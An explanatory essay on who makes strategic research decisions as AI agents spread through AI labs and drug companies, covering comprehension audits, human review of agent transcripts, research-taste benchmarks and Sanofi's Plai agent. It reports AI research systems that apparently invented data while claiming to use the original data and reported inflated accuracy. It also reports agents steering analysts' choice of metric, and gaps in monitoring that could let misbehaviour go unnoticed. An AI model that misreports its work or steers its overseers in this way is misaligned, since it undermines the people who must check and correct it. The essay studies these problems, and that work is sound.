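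Preferences that hardly matter in one project can add up across a company. Among ten human analysts, some will prefer yield per hectare and others yield per unit of cost, so their preferences will partly cancel out. Ten agents built on the same model may all have the same preference. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that arbitrary AI preferences, which nobody chose, could influence research directions and important policy decisions in this way. A research portfolio might slowly shift towards the kinds of experiment that one model favours, even if each approval was defensible.

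The case for accepting proposals on trust also depends on the stakes. Suppose that reviewing a proposal properly costs $20,000 in an executive's and her advisers' time, that the review catches half of the bad proposals, and that approving a bad one costs $2 million. The review then pays for itself only if more than 2% of proposals are bad:

20,000 / (0.5 × 2,000,000) = 0.02

If one proposal in 20 is bad, she should review them all. If the agents improve until only one in 200 is bad, she saves money by approving them without review. But when a failed training run would waste $1 billion, review is worth its cost even if only one proposal in 25,000 is bad. Approving most proposals with little scrutiny can therefore be rational for small experiments, but it is hard to justify for most strategic decisions.

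People form their habits on the frequent small decisions. If one proposal in 200 is bad and a review catches half of the bad ones, the executive would have to study 400 proposals on average to catch one. A Drexel University professor cited by Inc. Russia describes this as a hidden risk of adopting AI: when a system works reliably for months, employees may learn that checking rarely changes the result, but people still expect them to step in when it fails. The executive may also have no good estimate of how many proposals are bad, because she would have to keep checking to find out.

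### Testing whether people understand the research

Someone who can't explain a piece of research can't judge it, whatever share of proposals she approves. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose *comprehension audits*, which test whether the people responsible for AI-produced research understand it. They point out that Epoch AI's definition of "AI leads" doesn't require the person who approves the output to understand it.

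In an audit, an independent auditor would first choose a "contribution", such as a completed experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to a training recipe. The contribution might involve hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results would be accountable for all of it. After studying the contribution, the auditor would question the people responsible, as in a thesis defence, and they would have to answer without using AI. No single person would have to know everything, as long as somebody on the team understood each important aspect.

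The required depth depends on the subject:

| Subject | What the team must show |
|---|---|
| Architecture and design, how the implementation behaves, and the process followed | Deep understanding |
| Key findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate diligence |
| The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

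A team that fell below the minimum grade would have to stop developing the contribution, and any release that depended on it would have to wait until the team fixed the problem. Teams could appeal. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authorisation to release anything, and the company would have to roll back affected releases and add safeguards. The cost should be modest because auditors would examine only a sample of the work. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for advanced AI that makes continued development depend on evidence of human understanding.

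Understanding may be slipping. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world".

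Their own evidence comes from leading open-source AI projects, where outsiders can see both the code and the discussion of it. They compared human review with signs of AI use up to June 2026. The projects were producing more code, and people were writing fewer review comments per line. The rate of comments was far lower for code from automated accounts that run fleets of agents.

This is consistent with review falling behind, but comments per line are a rough measure. If the volume of code doubles and reviewers write as many comments as before, the rate halves even though nobody is working less carefully. Some AI-written code may also need fewer comments because another AI system has already corrected it. Volunteers on a public project may behave differently from a company's paid researchers, who can discuss a change in person. The finding is also about how code is checked, so it is little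 evidence of who chose the projects' direction.

Comprehension audits would help executives indirectly. A head of research who can't follow an experiment herself could rely on a colleague who does, and could ask that colleague hard questions. However, the audits examine the people who did the research rather than the executives who authorise the next step. They also demand the deepest understanding of design and implementation but only good familiarity with the findings, even though a decision to scale up depends mostly on the findings.

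An audit could also pass people whose choices an agent had steered. Most of the analysts in the Anthropic experiment could probably have defended their choice of productivity measure well, because the agent had given them good arguments for it, but that wouldn't show they had considered the alternative. An auditor could partly address this by asking the team to make the best case for the option it rejected and to say what evidence would have changed its mind. One could ask an executive the same questions before a large training run.

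### How much agent activity people review

People who doubt that human approval means much sometimes point out that humans look at very little of what agents do. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of it reaches dedicated human safety review. They infer from OpenAI's voluntary reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' trajectories (the records of their steps) went to people for review.

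Their estimate for Anthropic is lower still, at 0.0001% or less. It is based on one or two in every thousand transcripts being flagged, which implies a total of 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week. OpenAI's share looks at least ten times as high, but it covers coding trajectories passed on for review, while Anthropic's covers transcripts on its most-used internal platform that people actually reviewed. The gap therefore doesn't show that OpenAI supervises its agents more closely.

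Neither figure is a share of research decisions. Reviewers look for signs that an agent has done something harmful, such as disabling a safeguard, and have no reason to ask whether the experiment was worth running. Most transcripts contain no strategic decision. If a company made 200 such decisions a year and its executives spent a full day on each, the review share would include none of that work. A company could also have people read every tenth transcript for signs of sabotage while its executives approved each large training run without opening the proposal.

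The figures matter more when the strategic decision is whether to give agents more freedom. An executive making that decision will want to know how often the agents misbehave, and she depends on the monitors and the human reviewers behind them to find out. Outside testers have planted failures to see what the monitors at both companies miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its human review step or the AI summaries that feed into it, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. If few warnings reach the executive, she can't yet tell whether the agents are behaving well or the reviewers are missing misbehavior.

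## Whether AI systems can choose what to research

An executive who accepts an AI system's proposals on trust risks wasting months of work and a lot of computing power on research that isn't worth doing. If the system chooses badly, a sensible company would be slow to hand over the choice, and we should doubt any company that claimed to have done so. But if the system chooses better than the company's own researchers, leaving the choice to people means doing less valuable research, and the pressure to hand it over grows.

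AI researchers call the skill of choosing what to research *research taste*, and several teams have tried to measure parts of it. Three of their studies used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It nearly matched expert researchers in one, beat researchers' ideas in another and had both of its papers rejected in the third. People had settled much more in advance in the first two studies, which helps explain the different results.

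### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its test does not cover picking problems. It gives an AI system a problem and a numerical score to improve, then measures how efficiently the system chooses experiments.

The eight tasks are secret, so that future models can't learn the answers, but Jaffe and Sherburn describe one they didn't use. The researcher gets about five billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages, from 1.47 billion in Chinese down to 12 million in Zulu, and has to select 500 million for training a small language model. The score is how well that model predicts good-quality text, and every language counts equally. Filtering out spam might help, as might repeating the Zulu text many times. The researcher can only find out by running experiments,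 with a total of 40 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip.

To separate taste from programming skill, the system being tested never writes experimental code. It describes each experiment to a second AI system, which runs it and reports the results without interpreting them. Human experts worked the same way and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were measured against the best attempt.

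The main measure, the *compute multiplier*, compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. A model that needs ten hours to get where the expert got in 30 has a multiplier of 3. The *performance multiplier* ignores time and compares the final results, with a deliberately weak solution counting as 0 and the expert's as 1. These are some of the results:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% confidence interval) | Performance multiplier |
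|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.59 (0.33–1.49) | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 (0.31–0.71) | 0.89 |
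| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Only Opus 5.5 clearly outperforms the experts in the table, because the other models' intervals that reach above 1 also extend below it. The standard is demanding, though, because it compares each model's average over six runs with the best of several people. The best models also match the expert's result well before they surpass it. Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time to match that result but finished only slightly ahead.

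How quickly AI models improve matters for whether companies hand over research decisions. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, had a multiplier of 0.12. A company that let it choose the experiments would have needed about eight times as much computing time as one that relied on a top expert, so a claim that AI was directing research that autumn would have been hard to believe. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months, compared with every 14 months before. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, while an expert's cost $9,123. If these results carried over to a company's own research, leaving the choice of experiments to people would more than double the computing time and add their salaries.

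These results may not carry over fully to real AI development, which uses far more than one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed the tasks to be easy to score, usually in under ten minutes. The experts were more careful about chance than Fable 5.1. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later disregarded any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which would be costly if an executive paid for a large training run because of one lucky small one.

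The models also did nothing very original. An AI classifier examined 540 of their final submissions and found no components that were new to the research literature. It found none in the experts' submissions either, so this may reflect the tasks and the 40-hour limit as much as the models.

### Predicting which idea will work

Executives more often choose between proposals before anyone knows the results, and an earlier study came closer to testing this. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training. The task was to predict which idea had done better on a given set of benchmarks.

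Ordinary models did about as well as chance. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of research ideas and let it consult summaries of older papers. This system was correct on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs and 63.6% accurate on unpublished ideas, which could not have been in its training data.

They also compared it with 25 experts on 45 pairs about language models. The system answered 29 correctly (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts on each pair was correct on 22 (48.9%). Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raises the human score to 27. With so few pairs, luck could explain much of the system's lead.

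The experts scored low even though they knew the field, but they spent only about nine minutes on each pair. That is more like an executive reading a summary than a team thinking about a problem for months. If executives choose between competing methods no better than the experts did, an AI system wouldn't have to be very good to improve on their choices.

Newer models can make some forecasts of this kind without special training, which could save researchers the cost of running some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows.

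Anthropic has tested how well its models choose the next step in its own research. It took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, showed models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the results don't show that Claude usually chooses better than researchers do, but they do suggest that newer models are better at this than older ones.

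### When nobody supplies a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much more to decide. They took the central questions of two not-yet-published papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. An agent running Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each question, with $3,000 for model use and extra money for computing. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

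The agents did all the engineering. They fixed problems with rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although the team had to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents. The original researchers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began well, with hypotheses resembling the researchers' own early ideas, but gave up on them after small and unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one, even though it had 110 hours left. It failed to build the detector it was working on and eventually argued that such a detector could not exist. AI reviewers kept telling the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One of the original researchers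 observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

These were small-scale go/no-go decisions about when to drop a line of work, when to spend more on it and when to start again. An executive who handed them to these agents would have received two tidy reports that her approach didn't work, neither supported by good evidence.

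Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some leading members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures, except that this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Both models are now well behind the best, so newer ones might do better. But a general lack of skill can't easily explain the result, because Opus 4.8's final results on TasteVal were about as good as the best experts'. It could choose experiments well when it had a score to check whether they were working, but it did much worse when it had to judge for itself what would count as a good answer.

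### When people define success first

Projects have gone much better when their results could be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each method for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared the scores.

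The best methods improved all ten behaviours, including on tests the agents had never seen, but did not eliminate the problems. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was picked from about 150 attempts. In a better comparison, Chen and colleagues told the agents to begin with a researcher's idea in 30 runs and let them choose their own starting point in another 30. The two sets of runs did about equally well, so these agents may not need experienced people to suggest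 a method.

The agents did need people to define success. Chen and colleagues chose the ten behaviours, the three to five benchmarks for each, the hidden tests and the rule that a method must not make the model noticeably less capable. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over to other tests, which made their research much less useful.

The Anthropic project mentioned earlier, in which agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful human role was setting the direction, worked in a similar way. People wrote the scoring rubric and chose the research question, which was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The range of possible results was also clear from the start, from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers.

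Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between these limits in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. If the limits were, for example, 60% and 80%, the researchers would have brought the strong model to 64.6% and the agents would have brought it to 79.4%. Anthropic cautions that the result did not transfer cleanly to its full-scale models.

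The human "direction-setting" consisted of deciding what the project was about, what would count as progress and how to measure it. The agents then ran hundreds of hours of experiments to find the best way to make that progress.

### Choosing a method and choosing a goal

A score makes such a search much easier because it compensates for poor judgement. If each attempt has only a 3% chance of beating the best human idea, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 150 succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁵⁰, or about 99%. Agents that learn from one another's results should do better. Without a score, they might produce the same winning idea and not recognise it.

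Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of their tasks to estimate roughly how much it helps. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with only four tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the lower figure isn't a fair comparison with people. Even with the score hidden, the model was working on problems someone else had chosen. Researchers had also set the tasks behind OpenAI's success rates for agents, and people chose the target in automated laboratories where software picks the next experiment.

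*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), offers an explanation of why choosing the goal is different. It distinguishes *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from *fuzzy* ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but human judgement of others is systematically wrong. The paper puts steering a body of research in the latter group. Steering includes deciding which directions are worth pursuing, how to divide resources between them and whether the whole programme is broad enough, which describes the job of a head of research fairly well.

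Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. Where people judge badly, this training rewards proposals that merely look right, and the mistakes that remain tend to be those that people don't notice. An executive might therefore find an AI system's case for a new research direction convincing whether or not the direction is good. Her approval would then be poor evidence for the next executive deciding whether to trust the system.

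Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on research into whether advanced AI is safe, where a company can't release a dangerous system just to see what happens. Other research gets more feedback, since customers eventually reject a bad product and the results of work on a model's abilities are usually easy to measure. Their argument therefore applies less to most commercial research, although it applies more to choosing a field, where feedback is slow.

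It also doesn't follow that people choose better and should therefore keep the choice. Bowkis and colleagues themselves note that most nineteenth-century physicists mistakenly believed light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. If nobody can reliably tell a good research direction from a bad one in advance, executives will find it hard to show that an AI system chooses worse than they do, and AI companies will find it equally hard to show that it chooses better.

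Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if it never learned to choose goals well. It describes most progress in AI as incremental work in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Agents could do most of this while people set directions. Each person would then steer far more work, so a poorly chosen goal would waste more of it.

In the training recipe example, the evidence suggests that agents could soon choose most of the experiments, and perhaps already can. There is much less evidence on whether they should decide which explanation is more promising to investigate, losing track of the goal or bad planning. None of these studies tested whether AI can make the executives' choice between models that handle long tasks and models that are cheaper to run.

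Executives could still lose part of that choice if agents influence how success is measured, as they strongly did in the experiment with analysts. If a head of research asks for a more reliable model, agents might pick the benchmark used to measure reliability. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own measures eventually, and warn that a flaw in one would spread to all the research that relies on it. In TasteVal's hidden-score tasks, models already built their own tests in almost every run, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

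## Who decides in drug and materials laboratories

AI systems choose experiments best when they have a score to improve, and materials research can often supply one within hours. A machine can measure how much of a material a recipe produced or how well the material conducts electricity. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, researchers at three US government laboratories, Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley, have developed fully automated materials laboratories driven by AI, often called self-driving laboratories. Drug companies wait much longer for their most important score, because only trials in patients can establish whether a medicine works. Their executives also share decisions with regulators, who have far more say over new drugs than over new AI models.

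### How a self-driving laboratory picks an experiment

Suppose a company wants a better recipe for a battery material. Its laboratory might work like this:

1. People set the objective (the highest yield), the ingredients and temperatures the system may use, and a budget of 200 experiments.
2. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict the yield of each untried recipe. It also estimates how far off each prediction could be.
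3. A rule gives every recipe a score and picks the highest.
4. Robots mix, heat and measure the material.
5. The model adds the result to its data and updates its predictions. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat until the budget runs out or someone stops the system.

A common rule for step 3 is

a(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

Here *x* is a recipe and a(x) is its score. The model predicts a yield of μ(x), with uncertainty σ(x). The number κ (kappa) sets the weight on exploration, which means trying recipes the model knows little about. With two candidates left, the scores might be:

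| Candidate | Predicted yield (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Score if κ = 0 | Score if κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | 60 | 62 |
| B | 55 | 10 | 55 | 65 |

The system ignores uncertainty and picks candidate A when κ is 0, but picks candidate B when κ is 1. The choice switches at κ = 0.625, where both candidates score 61.25.

Testing B makes sense even though A has the higher predicted yield, because the company learns more from it. If B yields 52, the model's uncertainty about B and similar recipes falls sharply. Its uncertainty for B might fall to 1, which would lower B's score to 53, and the system would test A next. If B yields 68, the company has a recipe that yields more than the model predicted for A.

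### Who chose candidate B

The machine chose B in the sense that nobody at the company compared the two recipes. Its model also supplied B's predicted value of 55 and uncertainty of 10. If the model had put the uncertainty at 4, B would have scored 59, below A, with the same κ.

But whoever set κ decided how much yield the company would risk to gain information, and whoever wrote the objective decided that only yield counted. If B needed an expensive metal and the objective subtracted more than three points for it, A would score higher even with κ at 1. A recipe gets no score if it uses an ingredient that nobody put on the permitted list.

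The software therefore now chooses the next experiment, while people still choose the field, the budget, the question and whether to scale up the best recipe. They may have less control over κ than it seems, because its value may be a software default that nobody at the company ever considered. This is easy to fix, since anyone can recalculate the scores with a different κ. It is much harder to find out why an AI agent chose one line of research over another.

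A laboratory can use robots without having software choose the experiments. The trade magazine R&D World describes a "lights-out" laboratory that the company Parallel Bio is building, where robots will do only the physical work, handling liquids and collecting data around the clock, while biologists concentrate on designing the experiments.

Other systems go further than the formula, which can only rank recipes that people have allowed. Undark reports that Robin, an AI system from the non-profit FutureHouse, searched the literature, identified a possible treatment for a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test it and analysed the data.

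AI systems that report their own results need more checking. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues gave two AI research systems a task with deliberate errors in the data, so a perfect score was impossible. One system still reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100%, according to Undark. Both seem to have sometimes invented data and then stated in the final report that they had used the original data. An executive who read only the report would have had little chance of noticing. A self-driving laboratory is less exposed to this problem because it takes a physical measurement after each prediction, before choosing what to do next.

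### The decision points in drug development

A drug usually starts with a *target*, often a protein, that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on it, and the company tests the compound in the laboratory and in animals before giving it to people. Phase 1 trials mainly check safety and dose. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 trials test it in larger groups, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. Companies differ in who approves each step, but this is a common arrangement:

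| Go/no-go decision | Who normally signs it | What AI can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Work on this target | Head of research or a research committee | A ranked list of targets |
| Develop this compound | Research committee, plus any partner that is paying | Designs and predicted properties |
| Start Phase 1 | Development committee, with a regulator and an ethics committee able to block it | Simulated effects in people |
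| Start Phase 2 | Development committee | Better matching of patients to the trial |
| Start Phase 3 | Development committee and top executives, after talks with the regulator | Forecasts of cost, recruitment and the chance of success |
| Stop a trial early | The company, often on the advice of independent experts | Warnings that recruitment is slow |
| Apply for approval | Company executives | Draft reports |
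| Approve the drug | Regulator | Support for the regulator's own reviewers |

A drug company's most expensive decision is usually to start Phase 3. Paul Hudson, then chief executive of the French company Sanofi, said in McKinsey Quarterly's *Don’t delegate the AI revolution* that such a trial might cost $500 million and have a 30–35% chance of failing. He thought raising the chance of success from 70% to 80% would be "incredible". Across ten such trials, the expected number of failures would fall from three to two, saving $500 million otherwise spent on a drug that didn't work. A committee has good reason to take seriously any forecast that might achieve this.

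Some uses of AI could also remove decision points. Sanofi says simulating outcomes in virtual patients has in some cases helped it skip trial phases it considers unnecessary. When a company skips a phase, its executives lose both a chance to stop developing the drug and the patient data they would have used to decide.

Regulators add a check that executives can't waive. Recursion, an American company that uses AI to find and design drugs, wants to test its drug REC-4881 in people with familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease that causes many growths in the gut. *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the company and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have agreed on the design of the Phase 3 trial, which Recursion expects to start in the second half of 2027. The design includes a new measure of success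 based on these growths. This measure serves the same purpose as the objective in the battery example, and an AI system couldn't replace it with one that made the drug look better without the FDA noticing.

Companies also normally commit to a Phase 3 trial's main measure and method of analysis before they see the results. An AI agent that helps write up the trial therefore has much less room to steer the conclusion than the agents had in the experiment with analysts. It would have more influence over earlier research, where scientists can still choose among several reasonable measures.

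### The agent on Sanofi's committee

Sanofi has made the boldest public claims about AI in these decisions. Edgecliffe-Johnson reported in *How Paul Hudson runs Sanofi's AI 'Fight Club'* (September 2025) that Hudson opened drug development committee meetings with an AI agent's assessment of whether a drug should go on to the next phase. The agent also compared the drug with others in development and other uses of Sanofi's money.

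Sanofi calls the agent Plai (*AI Across the R&D Value Chain*, 2026). Plai, which Sanofi developed with the company Aily Labs, uses more than a billion data points from across the business to predict costs, recruitment times and each programme's chance of success. According to Sanofi, it takes part in every meeting that decides whether a molecule goes forward, and it recommends which programmes to accelerate and which to halt.

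Hudson has described the agent's advice in two ways. He told McKinsey Quarterly that the agent gives "a pure yes or no" on whether to go ahead with a Phase 3 trial. But in *Sanofi CEO*, an article for Fortune, Hudson (2026) wrote that it "does not simply give a yes or no answer" and puts each decision in context. Both could be true if the agent gives a verdict followed by reasons. The difference matters because committee members can check a recruitment forecast or a comparison with a rival drug, but they have nothing to examine in a bare "yes".

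In all the accounts, people make the final decision. Hudson compared the agent to Waze, a navigation app whose route a driver can ignore. Helen Merianos, who runs Sanofi's research portfolio, compared it to a colleague in an empty chair whom the others can debate. She also praised the racing team McLaren for being clear about who makes decisions, but she didn't say who makes them at Sanofi.

This is good evidence that AI advises on strategic decisions at a large drug company, but it doesn't show how much the advice matters. Neither Hudson nor Merianos says how often the committee has gone against the agent. In April 2025, Sanofi took forward an asthma drug that had missed its goal in Phase 2, according to BioWorld's *Sanofi advances asthma drug despite phase II miss*. The committee's decision would be evidence of real human control if the agent had advised against it, but could have come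 from either independent judgement or deference if the agent had advised in favour.

Two features of the arrangement probably increase the agent's influence. The committee hears from the agent first, before members have had to commit to a view, and the analysts who had not yet stated a view seem to have been the easiest to influence. Merianos also says that research meetings used to focus on validating the data and can now focus on strategy because automation handles the inputs. This is a gain if the inputs are right, but checking them was one way the committee could discover errors.

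The agent's advice also depends on how someone has told it to value a drug. Suppose drug A has a 60% chance of earning €1 billion and drug B has a 30% chance of earning €2.5 billion. B is worth more on average, at €750 million against €600 million, but an agent that gives heavy weight to the chance of success might recommend halting B. Sanofi says Plai's recommendations take account of unmet medical need, the likelihood of success and competition. The people who set the weights for these factors have much the same role as the person who sets κ, and they may have more influence over the portfolio than some committee members.

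### Information that staff used to filter

Hudson's account also contains some of the best evidence that AI can strengthen an executive's control. He told McKinsey Quarterly that in 2021 he walked into a meeting of 32 people and asked what they were doing. The leader answered, "We’re deciding how not to give you the data." The leader explained that it would not be wise to give him the data without telling him what to think about it.

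In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these employees were protecting their real authority by keeping their boss uninformed. An AI system that reads the company's data directly lets him get the information without going through them. A team that has spent a decade on a drug also has obvious reasons to recommend another trial. Hudson valued the agent's candour because it had not been "wedded to the project for 11 years" and had no career at stake.

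However, he told Edgecliffe-Johnson that he had no interest in AI and didn't understand it. An executive in that position no longer gets his information filtered by his staff, but he now depends on a system he can't easily question. Some of the authority his project teams lost may have gone to the people who built and configured the agent.

Having no career at stake also has a drawback. Sanofi's board replaced Hudson in February 2026 after a series of research setbacks, according to Fierce Pharma's *Sanofi ousts Paul Hudson after 'bumpy ride,' enlists Merck KGaA CEO*. The setbacks are weak evidence about the agent, because Sanofi must have chosen many of those drugs years earlier, but Hudson's removal shows that responsibility fell on him. An agent can't lose its job, which is one more reason for the separate approval that Fama and Jensen favoured.

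Sanofi has kept investing in AI under its new chief executive, Belén Garijo. In June 2026 it agreed with the French company Owkin to develop AI agents that would carry out complex research and development work autonomously, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Sanofi and Owkin partner to develop next-generation biopharma AI agents*. BioSpace reported that Sanofi's new head of research and development came from Xaira, an AI drug company.

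That same month, Sanofi stopped a Phase 3 trial of riliprubart, a drug for a nerve disease. According to Fierce Biotech's *Sanofi halts phase 3 autoimmune trial early over insufficient efficacy*, it did so because an independent data monitoring committee had analyzed interim results and found that the drug was unlikely to work well enough. Whatever Plai had predicted, Sanofi now had evidence from patients that outside experts had assessed. The company then had to decide for itself whether to continue a second Phase 3 trial in a different group of patients.

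### Portfolio cuts at an AI-first company

Recursion is a harder test of human control because AI has been central to the company from the start. In May 2025 it dropped three drugs in human trials and one at an earlier stage. Chris Gibson, its chief executive at the time, said the company's investment in AI was driving "a decisive, data-led portfolio strategy". Readers could easily take this to mean that AI chose which drugs to drop.

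The reasons that Recursion (2025) gave for the three drugs are more ordinary:

- REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain: early results had looked promising at the higher dose, but longer follow-up found no benefit.
- REC-2282, for an inherited disease that causes tumours of the nervous system: the lower dose passed a test of whether the trial was worth continuing, but the higher dose did not, and tumours shrank little at any dose.
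- REC-3964, for a bowel infection: existing treatments had improved, so fewer patients needed a new one. Recursion looked for another company to take it over.

The "data" in the first two cases came from patients. None of the stated reasons is a recommendation from an AI model, although models may have helped with the analysis. Someone also had to judge whether continuing REC-2282 at the lower dose was worthwhile. Given the same results, a company with more money or more optimism might have continued.

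Financial pressure also contributed to the cuts. Recursion had just merged with another AI drug company, Exscientia, and had lost about $464 million in 2024. An analyst quoted by BioPharma Dive (2025) called the cuts "inevitable" given how fast the company was spending its cash. Najat Khan, then head of research and development and now chief executive, said in Fierce Biotech's *After a decade of hype, Najat Khan is bringing Recursion back down* that she had led the change to the portfolio and that data had guided the decisions. The public record therefore suggests that Khan used trial results to make the decisions under financial pressure, much as an executive at a drug company without AI would.

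Recursion's partners make some of its other go/no-go decisions. Recursion designs compounds to a profile that Sanofi sets, and Sanofi pays when the work reaches agreed milestones. In November, Recursion (2026) announced that Sanofi had taken up its option on the collaboration's first drug candidate, with a Phase 1 trial expected in 2027. A partner that spends its own money and has its own chemists is a stronger check than an executive who reads a summary, provided the partner examines the compound without relying on the same models.

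### What the rest of the industry reports

Most drug companies seem to use AI far more for documents than for decisions. The Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit that promotes collaboration in life sciences research, polled people at its London conference in April 2026. In Pistoia Alliance's *London 2026 Conference Press Release* (2026), the shares of respondents who saw the most benefit or value from AI in each area were:

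| Area | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Regulatory submissions and reporting | 54% |
| Research analysis | 21% |
| Automating workflows and experiments | 13% |
| The wet lab, where people handle chemicals and cells | 1% |

Just 4% reported tangible benefits for research leadership, and 69% said their organisation had no clear way to measure whether AI reduced the cost or time of drug research. Christian Baber, the alliance's chief portfolio officer, told R&D World he was disappointed that only 9% saw an impact on decision support. If these answers are typical, Sanofi's committee is unusual, as Merianos suggests.

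But the poll is quite rough. The 300 industry leaders often described as its sample are the people who attended the conference, and the alliance doesn't say how many of them answered. Even if all 300 did, 1% is three people. Respondents apparently had to name the area that benefited most, so someone who found AI moderately useful at the bench but more useful elsewhere would have been counted under the other area. The poll also measured benefit rather than influence, and an AI system could sway many decisions without improving them.

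According to Baber, drug companies are converging on a rule that nothing goes directly from a language model to a regulator: "It has to be looked at first." The models write drafts, and people produce the final version. Sapio Sciences, which sells research software with an AI agent called Elain, takes the same approach to laboratory records. Elain may help a scientist design an experiment, but one of Sapio's executives says "you're signing it, not Elain". The software logs what the scientist and the AI each did.

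A signature shows who is responsible, but the log covers only the AI use that the company knows about. In a survey of 150 laboratory scientists that Sapio ran in November 2025, 45% said they were using public AI tools through personal accounts. Sapio sells an approved alternative, so it has a commercial interest in that finding. If the figure is even roughly right, AI is influencing some experiments without being logged or authorised by an executive.

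### Who draws up the shortlist

A sceptic could argue that even though people sign every decision described above, AI has taken over the most important one. Executives choose from the drugs that reach them, and AI increasingly determines which drugs those are. Recursion (2026) reports that its platform reduces hundreds of biological signals to dozens of targets for laboratory testing within weeks.

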